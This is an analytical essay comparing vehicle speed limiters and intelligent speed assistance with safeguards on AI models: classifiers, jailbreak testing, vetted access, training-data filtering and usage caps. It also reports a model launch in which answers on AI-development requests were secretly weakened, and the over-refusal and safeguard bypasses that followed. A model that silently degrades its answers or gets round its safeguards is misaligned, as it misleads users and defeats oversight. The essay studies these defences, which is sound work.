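Only speed control is a cap in the ordinary sense. The sound option is a very mild form of advisory ISA. If a driver does 65 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, a symbol flashes, the car beeps three seconds later, and the beeping stops within another five seconds. The driver can ignore it and keep speeding, and the car need not beep again as long as the driver keeps a steady foot on the accelerator, stays above the limit and does not enter a zone with a lower one.

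The regulation also lets the driver switch off the whole system or only the warning, but the system must come back on each time the car starts. Switching it back on must not take more steps than switching it off. ETSC had asked that drivers be able to disable ISA for the rest of a journey only when the car was stationary and through a sequence of actions. It had also wanted systems to show the right limit for at least 95% of the distance in road tests, but the final rule requires 90%.

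These requirements applied to new models from 6 July 2022 and to all new vehicles from 7 July 2024, but not to cars already on the road. The rules limit what a car may record about individual speeding incidents, but require manufacturers to report totals, including how much driving is done with ISA on and off and how often drivers override it. The data can come from test fleets or from owners who agree to share it. If those owners are typical, the figures could show much better than any survey whether drivers reject the beep more than the other options.

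The two sides have since found some common ground. When the EU was considering leaving most roads out of a planned database of speed limits, ACEA and ETSC issued a joint statement, *Vehicle manufacturers and safety experts call for database of all speed limits* (ETSC, 2023). Better data would reduce false warnings, which carmakers and safety groups had both feared for different reasons.

### Britain and the EU's next step

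Great Britain had left the EU before the mandate took effect and did not adopt it, although Northern Ireland follows the EU's vehicle rules. Many new cars sold in Britain still have ISA, because manufacturers sell much the same models there as in the EU. In January 2026, the British government published a road safety strategy and began consulting on whether to require new vehicles to have a package of safety technologies like the EU's.

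The EU may go further. Hughes (2026), in *EU Wants To Slow Down Fast Drivers Using Satellites In Orbit*, citing the Daily Mail, reports that satellite-controlled limits could arrive as early as 2030 and would hold cars to the speed limit whatever the driver did, which would be mandatory ISA. This is only a newspaper report of a possible rule, however. Regulation 2019/2144 guarantees drivers the right to override the system and to switch it off, and the Commission could not remove those rights through technical rules alone. The European Parliament and the member states would have to agree to change the regulation.

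Much of the hardware for limiting a car's speed already exists, according to Carscoops' *Your Car Already Has The Hardware To Stop You Speeding*. Marco te Brömmelstroet, a professor of urban mobility in Amsterdam, hopes people will one day find it unbelievable that drivers could once go as fast as they liked in cities. Critics object to governments or manufacturers controlling a car that someone else has bought.

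Their objection is more serious for a connected car than for a sealed governor in 1923, because whoever controls the software could later change the limit or add restrictions without the owner's consent. There would also still be a safety case for letting drivers override the limit when they are overtaking or when the system has the wrong speed limit.

### California's warning bill

American states have been more cautious. In January 2024, Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 961, a bill that would have stopped new cars in California from going more than 10 mph over the speed limit, with a temporary override for the driver. This was too strict for the legislature, and Wiener soon replaced the limiter with a warning. The version that passed would have required only a brief sound and visual signal when a car exceeded the limit by more than 10 mph, starting with the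 2030 model year.

Safety campaigners supported the bill, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major crashes, had already recommended that regulators require ISA in new cars. Carmakers' groups and the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the federal government should set vehicle standards. Republican legislators said the system could make cars more expensive and distract drivers.

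Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a separate California rule would create a patchwork of regulations and could disrupt NHTSA's study of ISA. His veto message did not dispute that warnings could save lives.

Opponents in Cincinnati had made a similar argument about a wall around the city, but it was weaker in California. The state is such a large market that manufacturers would probably have fitted the warning nationwide, and they were already building ISA into cars for Europe. Federal law overrides a state's vehicle standard when a different federal standard covers the same aspect of performance, and no federal standard covered ISA. The industry could still have challenged the law in court, and a national rule would certainly have been simpler. But none existed, so after the veto, new cars in California still didn't have to warn drivers who were speeding.

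### American truckers against American truckers

Truck limiters divided the American trucking industry. In 2006, the American Trucking Associations (ATA), which represents many large carriers, asked the government to require limiters set at 68 mph on new heavy trucks. Road Safe America, a campaign group whose founders had lost their son in a crash with a truck, and several carriers made a similar request. Ten years later, NHTSA and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, proposed to require limiters on new vehicles over 26,000 pounds. They estimated the effects of three possible speed limits but did not choose one.

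| Maximum speed | Estimated lives saved each year |
|---|---|
| 60 mph | 162–498 |
| 65 mph | 63–214 |
| 68 mph | 27–96 |

The ranges are wide because the agencies knew little about how small speed changes affect fatal crashes. The choice of speed mattered just as much, because the estimated benefit of a 60 mph cap was at least five times that of a 68 mph cap.

ATA disliked the 2016 proposal, partly because the agencies had not studied what happens when trucks and cars travel at different speeds. It still supported limiters in principle, and later backed a cap of 65 mph, or 70 mph for trucks with automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control. Many large carriers already limited their own trucks, so a legal cap would have cost them little and taken away an advantage from competitors who drove faster. This helps explain why companies would lobby for a limit on their own product, though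 it does not make their safety argument wrong.

OOIDA, the owner-operators' association that had backed the court challenge in Ontario, led the opposition. It again argued that slower trucks would cause more crashes with cars. Many of its members also felt that professional drivers should choose a safe speed for the conditions, and that a single limit set in Washington could not suit every road.

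The collision records from Ontario only partly count against the first argument. Ontario's cap was slightly above the speed limit on its main highways, but some American states have limits of 80 mph or more. A truck capped at 65 mph there would be at least 15 mph below the limit, and the Ontario records don't show how a gap that large affects traffic. ISA would avoid this problem, but the agencies had proposed a governor.

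FMCSA revived the plan in 2022 and received more than 15,000 comments, many from drivers who opposed it. In July 2025, under a new administration that had promised to ease the burden on truckers, the two agencies withdrew the proposal. They cited safety and policy concerns and gaps in the data. Many large carriers still limit their own trucks, but they compete with carriers that do not.

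## How caps on AI models are built

A cap on an AI model, unlike a truck's governor, has to prevent a few kinds of help while leaving the model as useful as before for everything else. Developers do this in four main ways. They screen requests and answers with safety classifiers, reserve less restricted versions for vetted users, leave dangerous material out of the training data, or limit how much each customer can use the model.

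Removing training material is the only one of these methods that changes what the model itself can do, while the others control what people can get out of it. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, distinguishes whether a model has dangerous knowledge from whether it will readily give that knowledge to a terrorist. It assumes that all of the most capable models will eventually have the knowledge, since a model that can reason like a PhD chemist will also understand explosives.

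### Safety classifiers

Most developers train their chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but prompts known as jailbreaks can get around that training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a large set of jailbreaks about chemical weapons, and 86% succeeded. A safety classifier adds a check that does not depend on the model's refusals.

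Sharma and colleagues built a system at Anthropic with one classifier for requests and another for answers. Suppose a customer asks how to purify a restricted chemical. The input classifier scores the request, and if the score is above a set threshold, the model never answers. Otherwise, the model starts writing, and the output classifier updates its score with every token (a word or part of a word). As soon as this classifier predicts that the complete answer will be harmful, the system stops the response.

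This system refused whatever it flagged. If it fell back to a weaker model instead, an innocent customer would still get something useful, and a malicious one would get only what the weaker model can provide. This is safe only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability.

To train the classifiers, the researchers wrote a "constitution", a list in plain English of what the model may and may not help with. The list allowed explaining high-school chemistry but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote thousands of sample conversations, some allowed and some not, and the researchers translated and rephrased them to add variety. If a new danger appears, the developer can change the list and generate new examples.

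The first version was very hard to jailbreak but almost unusable, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

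The researchers then built an improved version that covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5% and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000. These results come from automated tests. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on the earlier version, which refused 44% of traffic, so they do not show how the much more practical version would have held up.

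Even a partly successful attack may be of limited use to someone planning a complicated crime. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a process with several steps, where an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one. For ten steps, the chance of getting all the detailed answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. An attacker who already knows some of them would do much better.

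### The 2026 successor

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, described a stronger system that uses less compute in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. An "exchange classifier" reads the answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless without the request. To save compute, a lightweight classifier checks every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The first classifier can be oversensitive because it doesn't refuse anything by itself.

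The third change meant that the first check needed almost no computation. While a model writes, it produces large sets of internal numbers, called activations, that represent what it is processing. A linear probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds the results to get a score for harm. In one example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

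In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% to the second classifier. The decision then depends on a weighted average of the two scores. The researchers ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of requests.

They also paid people to attack each design. In the table, a serious weakness is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

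| Design | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is lower cost. If the older classifiers added about 24% to the cost of running a model, as they did in the 2025 tests, the new system would add less than 1%.

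Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from where the researchers set the thresholds, or from the traffic they measured, rather than from the new design.

The evidence that the final system is harder to attack than the other new designs is also thin. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, they would have found between three and four on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. No one found an attack that worked on all eight questions in about 1,736 hours of testing. However, experts outside the paid programme found such broadly effective attacks on the two-classifier design, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

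### Why most alarms are false

A classifier can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, because so few requests are harmful. Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of those but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. In 10 million requests:

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless requests | 9,999,900 | About 50,000 |

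That is about 505 false alarms for each correct one, so a request this classifier flags has a 99.8% chance of being harmless.

More generally, if a share h of requests is harmful, and the classifier catches a share c of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, there are f(1 − h) / (c × h) false alarms for each correct one. Catching more harmful requests barely changes this ratio, since raising c from 99% to 99.9% only reduces it from 505 to about 500. Lowering f reduces it much more. If f were 0.05%, roughly the share of traffic that the 2026 system flagged, there would be about 50 false alarms for each correct one. For there to be only one, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless requests.

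The 1 in 100,000 rate is an assumption. If harmful requests were ten times as common, there would be a tenth as many false alarms for each correct alarm.

False alarms are less of a problem for speed warnings because speeding is common. Drivers in the British trial sped for about 40% of their distance on 30 mph roads before the cap came on. Suppose a warning system was wrong for 10% of the total distance on these roads, and was equally likely to be wrong whether or not the driver was speeding. It would warn correctly for 36% of the distance and falsely for 6%, a ratio of six to one. The AI classifier in the example makes far fewer mistakes, but almost all of its alarms are false.

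Because most flags are false alarms, closing an account after one flag would punish hundreds of innocent people for each guilty one. Having staff review every flag would take a lot of work and uncover very little misuse. Fallback to a weaker model is attractive because each false alarm does less harm, although a scientist who is paying for the best model may not be satisfied with it.

False alarms also fall mainly on certain people. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers had a more noticeable effect on harmless chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than a separate classifier did. If everyone faced the same 0.05% risk per request, a person who sent 20 requests a day would have one flagged about every 100 days. Because the risk is uneven, a chemistry teacher could have requests flagged often, while most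 other customers never notice the cap.

### Trusted access

Companies can spare some of these people by checking who they are. OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests for help stealing login details, and uses classifiers to look for suspicious activity. It acknowledges that these controls can interfere with legitimate security work. The wording of a request may not show whether it comes from a criminal looking for a way into a company's network or from someone the company hired to find that way in first.

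OpenAI introduced a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, individuals verify their identity on a website, and companies can apply for a whole team. People who show that they work in cyber defence can move up to higher tiers, and those in the highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios saw this as a move from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them, and contrasted it with Anthropic's more cautious approach.

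With trusted access, the model's answer depends on both the request and the user's status. An unverified user who asks for help testing a security flaw might get a general explanation, while a verified defender might get working code. Any driver can override voluntary ISA, but the AI company decides who can override the model's cap.

Vetted users still face some limits. OpenAI restricts the more dangerous requests even for verified defenders using GPT-5.5, and also offers a specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to an OpenAI help page, approved companies may not pass their access on to customers or build it into public products. Otherwise, one approved company could open the model to thousands of unvetted people.

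OpenAI may also limit the most permissive models where it cannot see how people use them. This particularly affects customers with "zero data retention", meaning OpenAI does not keep their requests. The company wants to monitor customers as well as check their identity, because an identity check cannot guarantee what someone will do later. Monitoring is a drawback for a security firm, which may have promised its own clients that nobody else will see their code.

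Trusted access can also come before an open release. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai judged its GLM-5.3 model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed publishing the weights by two weeks. During the delay, it gave access only to selected security partners, as described in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Two weeks gives defenders some time to find and fix problems, but vetting no longer limits who can use the model once anyone can download it.

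### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can try to keep a model from ever learning dangerous material. Bostrom doubted that anyone could tell which data were safe to give a very intelligent machine. Researchers can test the approach on today's models by removing a subject from the training data and measuring what the model still knows about it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters (weights). They wanted to remove knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon. As a stand-in for that knowledge, they used a public set of questions on risky but less sensitive biology.

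Their filter first searches every training document for suspicious terms, using a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged. The rest could then go to a classifier, which separates dangerous biology from ordinary biology. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed all the flagged documents (8.42%), along with 9.36% of the documents in a final phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

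The filtered models scored no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. On multiple-choice questions, they scored above chance but below the unfiltered model. The researchers first had to remove some of these questions because models could guess the answers. Always choosing the longest of the four options would have scored 46% on the original test. Filtering caused no visible loss in the models' general abilities.

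O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge through extra training, called fine-tuning, as someone who downloaded the weights might do. Filtering remained effective after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, while safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia articles undid one of those safeguards, but it did not restore the knowledge that the filter had kept out.

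This resistance is impressive compared with that of other methods but still modest, since the fine-tuning took only about 17 hours on two powerful chips. O'Brien and colleagues think the text needed for fine-tuning would be harder to get than the computing power. The public biology questions and documents cost over $200,000 to create, and a collection of truly dangerous material might need rarer expertise.

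Filtering also does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it. A filtered model could still answer questions correctly when given the relevant scientific abstract. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects, reduced this problem, but no combination of safeguards withstood every attack. The weakness with supplied information matters less than it first seems, because a person who already has the right document needs less help from the model.

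The same weakness could be useful to a company that hosts its own model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users. An approved virologist would then get informed answers from a model that itself contains little information about the subject.

The researchers tried to strengthen the filter by confusing the model they were training. They had a language model rewrite the dangerous documents with false information and added the false versions to the training data, but this often raised the trained model's score on the biology questions. They suspect that the false documents still made it familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

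Filtering may also work only against certain dangers. Earlier studies that removed rude or hateful text did not reliably produce models that were harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues think this is because scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency to be rude, or to comply with harmful requests, can develop from almost any text. If they are right, filtering is better at keeping out specialist knowledge than at preventing misaligned goals.

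### Finer filters and active suppression

Removing a whole document from the training data because of one dangerous paragraph also discards the harmless text around it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's ability in biology, a closely related subject. On medical text, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, performed like a model trained on unfiltered data with about 7,000 times less computing. Removing whole documents was equivalent to a reduction of only about 30 times.

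The filters became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging because commercial models are far larger. Filtering tokens also did less damage to the models' ability in biology than filtering documents when both removed the same amount of medical ability. Rathi and Radford could still train the filtered models to refuse medical questions, and the training worked better than it did on unfiltered models. That result eases a common worry that a model must understand a danger to refuse to help with it.

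In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added a second measure to data filtering. Normal training adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts text better. After every 50 normal steps on filtered data, Glarou and Jaggi took one step in the opposite direction using medical documents they had removed, which made the model worse at predicting medical text.

They then measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers a model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion parameters, a model trained with only the document filter needed 0.10 million tokens, while one with the extra suppression needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. For their smallest model, the suppression increased the tokens needed only about threefold, so this method also seems to work better on larger models.

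But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used in the original training. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted over a hundred times more fine-tuning, though the two tests measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical prose partly by picking up its style, while the biology questions required particular facts. Suppression also made the model somewhat worse at biology than filtering alone did.

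Developers of biological AI already filter training data as a safeguard. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the makers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out many viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that no one had tested how well filtering resists tampering in such models, or how that resistance changes with model size.

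### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI applied a cap of this kind to Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that the company made it by giving its earlier model, Kimi K3, much more training. Kimi K3 already had some ability to attack networks. TechInformed reports that when British and American government evaluators gave it initial access to a simulated company network, it completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts.

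The new model's hacking ability rose steadily as Moonshot trained it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage, where the model learns by attempting tasks. Moonshot removed both but kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then tested whether the model could write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

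| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cap roughly doubled the share of tasks that Kimi K3 failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it removed fewer than 10 of the about 57 points that the new training would have added to the model's score, so the model Moonshot released is still much better at hacking than the one before it.

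The effect was probably so much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance* for two reasons. First, Moonshot built on a finished model, so the cuts could not remove what Kimi K3 had already learned. Second, hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Someone who understands a program well enough to repair it can often see how to break it, whereas a model can be good at most of biology without knowing much about dangerous viruses.

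Moonshot's goal was also limited. It wanted to avoid advancing what freely available models can do, and the cap met that goal, because DeepSeek's open model scored higher. Moonshot also said that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still behind the best closed models, and argued that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. For a company whose software has one of these flaws, however, 81% is still high.

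### Usage limits

The simplest cap limits how much each customer can use a model. The company counts the customer's requests or tokens, and once they reach their allowance, the model stops answering them until the next period. The cap doesn't affect the quality of the answers before that point. For trucks, the nearest equivalent is the limit on driving hours rather than the speed governor.

A usage limit is useful against harms that need volume. A fraudster limited to 100 messages a day would need 500 days to generate 50,000 personalised scam messages. The limit does almost nothing against a harm that needs only one good answer.

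Usage limits can also make a classifier harder to defeat. Paid testers attacking Anthropic's 2026 system made over 100 attempts an hour and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. With a limit of 100 requests a day, one account would need more than five years to make that many. This assumes the attacker has only one account and is no better at finding weaknesses than the testers were.

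The limit also applies to honest customers who use the model a lot. The counter can't distinguish a researcher who wants to summarise 5,000 papers from the fraudster. Companies can raise the allowance for customers who pay more, but being able to pay is weak evidence that someone is trustworthy.

### What each cap costs and who can remove it

Classifiers, identity checks and usage counters run on the company's own computers. Anyone who downloads an open model therefore gets the weights without these controls, and the company cannot recall the model afterward.

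| Cap | Cost to honest users | Who can remove it | Does it survive release of the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier | False alarms, especially for scientists and security workers; a small computing cost | The company hosting the model | No; anyone can run the model without it |
| Trusted access | Identity checks, less privacy, and exclusion for people who cannot prove their credentials | The company, one user or team at a time | No; everyone gets the same files |
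| Removing training material | Weaker answers in the removed subject and sometimes in related ones, even for experts | The developer, by training another version; anyone with the weights, suitable data and enough computing power | Yes, but further training can weaken it |
| Usage limit | Delays or higher prices for heavy users | The company hosting the model | No; only the user's own hardware limits use |

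## How users respond to a capped AI model

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a capped version of its strongest model, on 9 June 2026. Over the next two months, the company made a hidden limit visible, withdrew the model for 19 days because of a government order, tightened its cybersecurity filter and loosened its biology filter.

If Fable's cap blocks a harmless request, the user cannot simply override it. They can accept a weaker model's answer, complain, apply for trusted access or ask another model.

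### One model under two names

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of cyber defenders and companies that run critical software. It kept the model from the public, partly because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Two months later, Anthropic judged its safety classifiers strong enough for a general release of the next version. It released the same underlying model to everyone as Claude Fable 5, with cybersecurity limits in place, and to the vetted group as Claude Mythos 5, with those limits lifted.

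The limits were deliberately broad. In cybersecurity, they covered most steps of an attack, including scouting a network and writing code that exploits a flaw. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Fable's limits covered most of biology and chemistry. The company explained that its models had become much better at practical science. For example, Mythos-class models were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill is useful for gene therapy, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

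Fable also had limits on "distillation", which means using a model's answers to train a competing model, and on the development of advanced AI.

| Subject of the request | What happened at launch | Did the user get a notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered | Yes |
| Most biology and chemistry | Opus 4.8 answered | Yes |
| Distillation | Opus 4.8 answered | Yes |
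| Developing advanced AI models | Fable gave a deliberately weakened answer | No |

Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so the share of requests that triggered a fallback was probably much lower. For example, if every session had 50 requests and each request had a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a fallback, about 5% of sessions would include at least one.

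Fallbacks were also more common for some users than for others, which the average doesn't show. Anthropic said that Fable performed as well as Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback, but this didn't help a toxicologist, who was paying for a model that rarely answered.

Anthropic admitted that the classifiers would catch harmless requests and frustrate people. It chose a crude cap because a more precise one would have taken longer to build, and it later estimated that waiting for better biology classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. For a programmer or a financial analyst, a model that avoids biology is clearly better than no model, so the choice made sense for most customers, though it caused problems for a minority.

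Business customers also gave up some privacy. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days to investigate attacks spread over many requests. It promised to log every time an employee looked at the data and not to train new models on it.

### The hidden limit on AI research

The limit on AI development drew by far the loudest protest, although Anthropic expected it to affect only about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company disclosed the limit in one part of a 319-page safety document. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that the launch announcement did not mention it.

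Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes a passage covering requests such as building the software that trains a large model across many machines, or designing AI chips. Fable would still answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful without the user's knowledge, for instance by changing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity.

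Anthropic worried that its models could speed up other developers who were building equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, the company also cited national security, saying it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips.

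Researchers objected within hours of the launch, and many were angriest about the secrecy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage". Will Brown of the AI start-up Prime Intellect told WIRED that developers would not have known whether they were breaking Anthropic's rules (*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). He added that the policy could have hindered the outside organisations that test AI models for safety.

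Nathan Lambert, who works on open models and writes Interconnects, called an AI that becomes less intelligent without telling its user "categorically misaligned". That is too broad a use of the term, because Fable was doing what its developer, Anthropic, intended, and the conflict was between Anthropic and its customers. But Lambert's practical complaint is valid, because customers cannot rely on a product that may become less capable without notice.

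Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, said it would hold back people who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai called for the opposite policy, in which the company with the best model would stop using it for frontier AI research and let everyone else have access. He argued that Anthropic's policy would let the leader move further ahead.

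A hidden limit on 0.03% of traffic can cause this much anger because it makes users doubt many more answers than it weakens. If a researcher asks Fable for training code and the resulting model performs badly, the researcher may have made a mistake, Fable may have made an ordinary error, or Anthropic may have weakened the answer. Because users aren't told when an answer has been weakened, the researcher can't rule out the last possibility and has reason to doubt every answer about AI development, including the good ones.

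Anthropic backed down on 10 June, the day after the launch. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Customers who reach the model through their own software would be told why a request was refused. Lambert welcomed the quick change but wrote that it did not fully restore trust. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison wrote that Anthropic should have dropped the restriction altogether.

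### Why a visible limit catches more harmless requests

Anthropic used ClaudeDevs, its account for developers, to explain why it had originally hidden the limit, according to *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. It said a hidden limit is harder to probe, so the company could aim it narrowly and release it quickly with few false positives. To stop users from working around a visible limit, Anthropic would have to accept more false positives until its classifiers improved.

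Someone trying to get past a limit learns at once that a request has failed if a notice makes the fallback visible, but has to work out whether the answer is any good if the limit is hidden. In AI development, this can be slow and expensive, because a flaw in training code may not show up until someone has trained a model with it.

When people can see that a request has triggered the fallback, they can map the boundary and look for useful requests just outside it. The developer can respond by moving the boundary outwards so that those requests also trigger the fallback, but harmless requests in the added area then become false positives.

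A false positive wastes much less of a user's time when the user knows about it, so a visible limit can be better for honest users than a hidden one even if it flags more harmless requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a narrow hidden limit weakens the answers to ten harmless requests, and each time a researcher spends two days looking for a mistake that Anthropic introduced. That is 20 days of lost work. If a broader visible limit flags 100 harmless requests and users spend five minutes taking each one elsewhere, they lose a little over eight hours in total.

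The notice also helps people who measure model performance. One developer who replied to ClaudeDevs said users could now separate results by which model answered each prompt. With silent changes, a disappointing score could have reflected either Fable's real ability or Anthropic's interference.

Anthropic was probably right that hiding the limit made it harder to defeat. But the company had published the policy, so any developer it was worried about could have learned that Fable might give bad advice on training AI and checked the advice against another model. Honest customers who had not read the safety document were more likely to be misled.

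### The June shutdown

On Friday 12 June, after Fable had been on sale for three days, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company could not reliably check people's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern. Anthropic believed the concern was a reported way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It argued that one narrow bypass was not a reason to recall a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by leading AI companies.

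Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable to identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

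Anthropic had an interest in playing down the report, but it named the models in its claim, so anyone with the report can check the claim. The company also said researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, had tested the safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

The government may still have had reason to worry, because a small bypass can be an early sign of a larger one. Anthropic had reported at launch that British government testers had made progress towards a "universal" bypass, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. No one had found a complete universal bypass by the end of June, but Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model immune to bypasses.

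The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result "a fragile truce". Customers had been without the model for 19 days, over six times as long as they had been able to use it.

### A tighter filter for programmers

Fable came back with a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often.

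The extra false positives result from how Anthropic sets the boundary. Fable's classifiers block clearly dangerous requests, such as asking the model to combine several exploits into one attack. They also block ambiguous requests, such as asking it to find flaws in a program, which both defenders and attackers do, along with a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

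When the margin is large, a person who gets slightly past the boundary will usually reach only harmless material. Anthropic put the Amazon finding in this category and called it routine defensive work. By Anthropic's own account, the new classifier stopped something that was not very dangerous and made the model worse for programmers.

The fallback makes the safety gain look smaller still. When the new classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just found able to identify the same flaws. Someone using the reported technique might get much the same help from this weaker model, unless its own safeguards block the request. The classifier did help restore access to Fable, which mattered a great deal to customers, but this benefit is separate from preventing attacks.

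The 99% figure covers only this technique. It does not measure how well Fable resists bypasses in general.

*Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It* (Harvey, 2026) reports that users had mixed reactions to the relaunch. Besides the cap, subscribers faced rationing. They could spend at most half of their weekly allowance on Fable until 7 July, and after that they had to buy credits. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the frustration in July came from the classifiers and how much from rationing.

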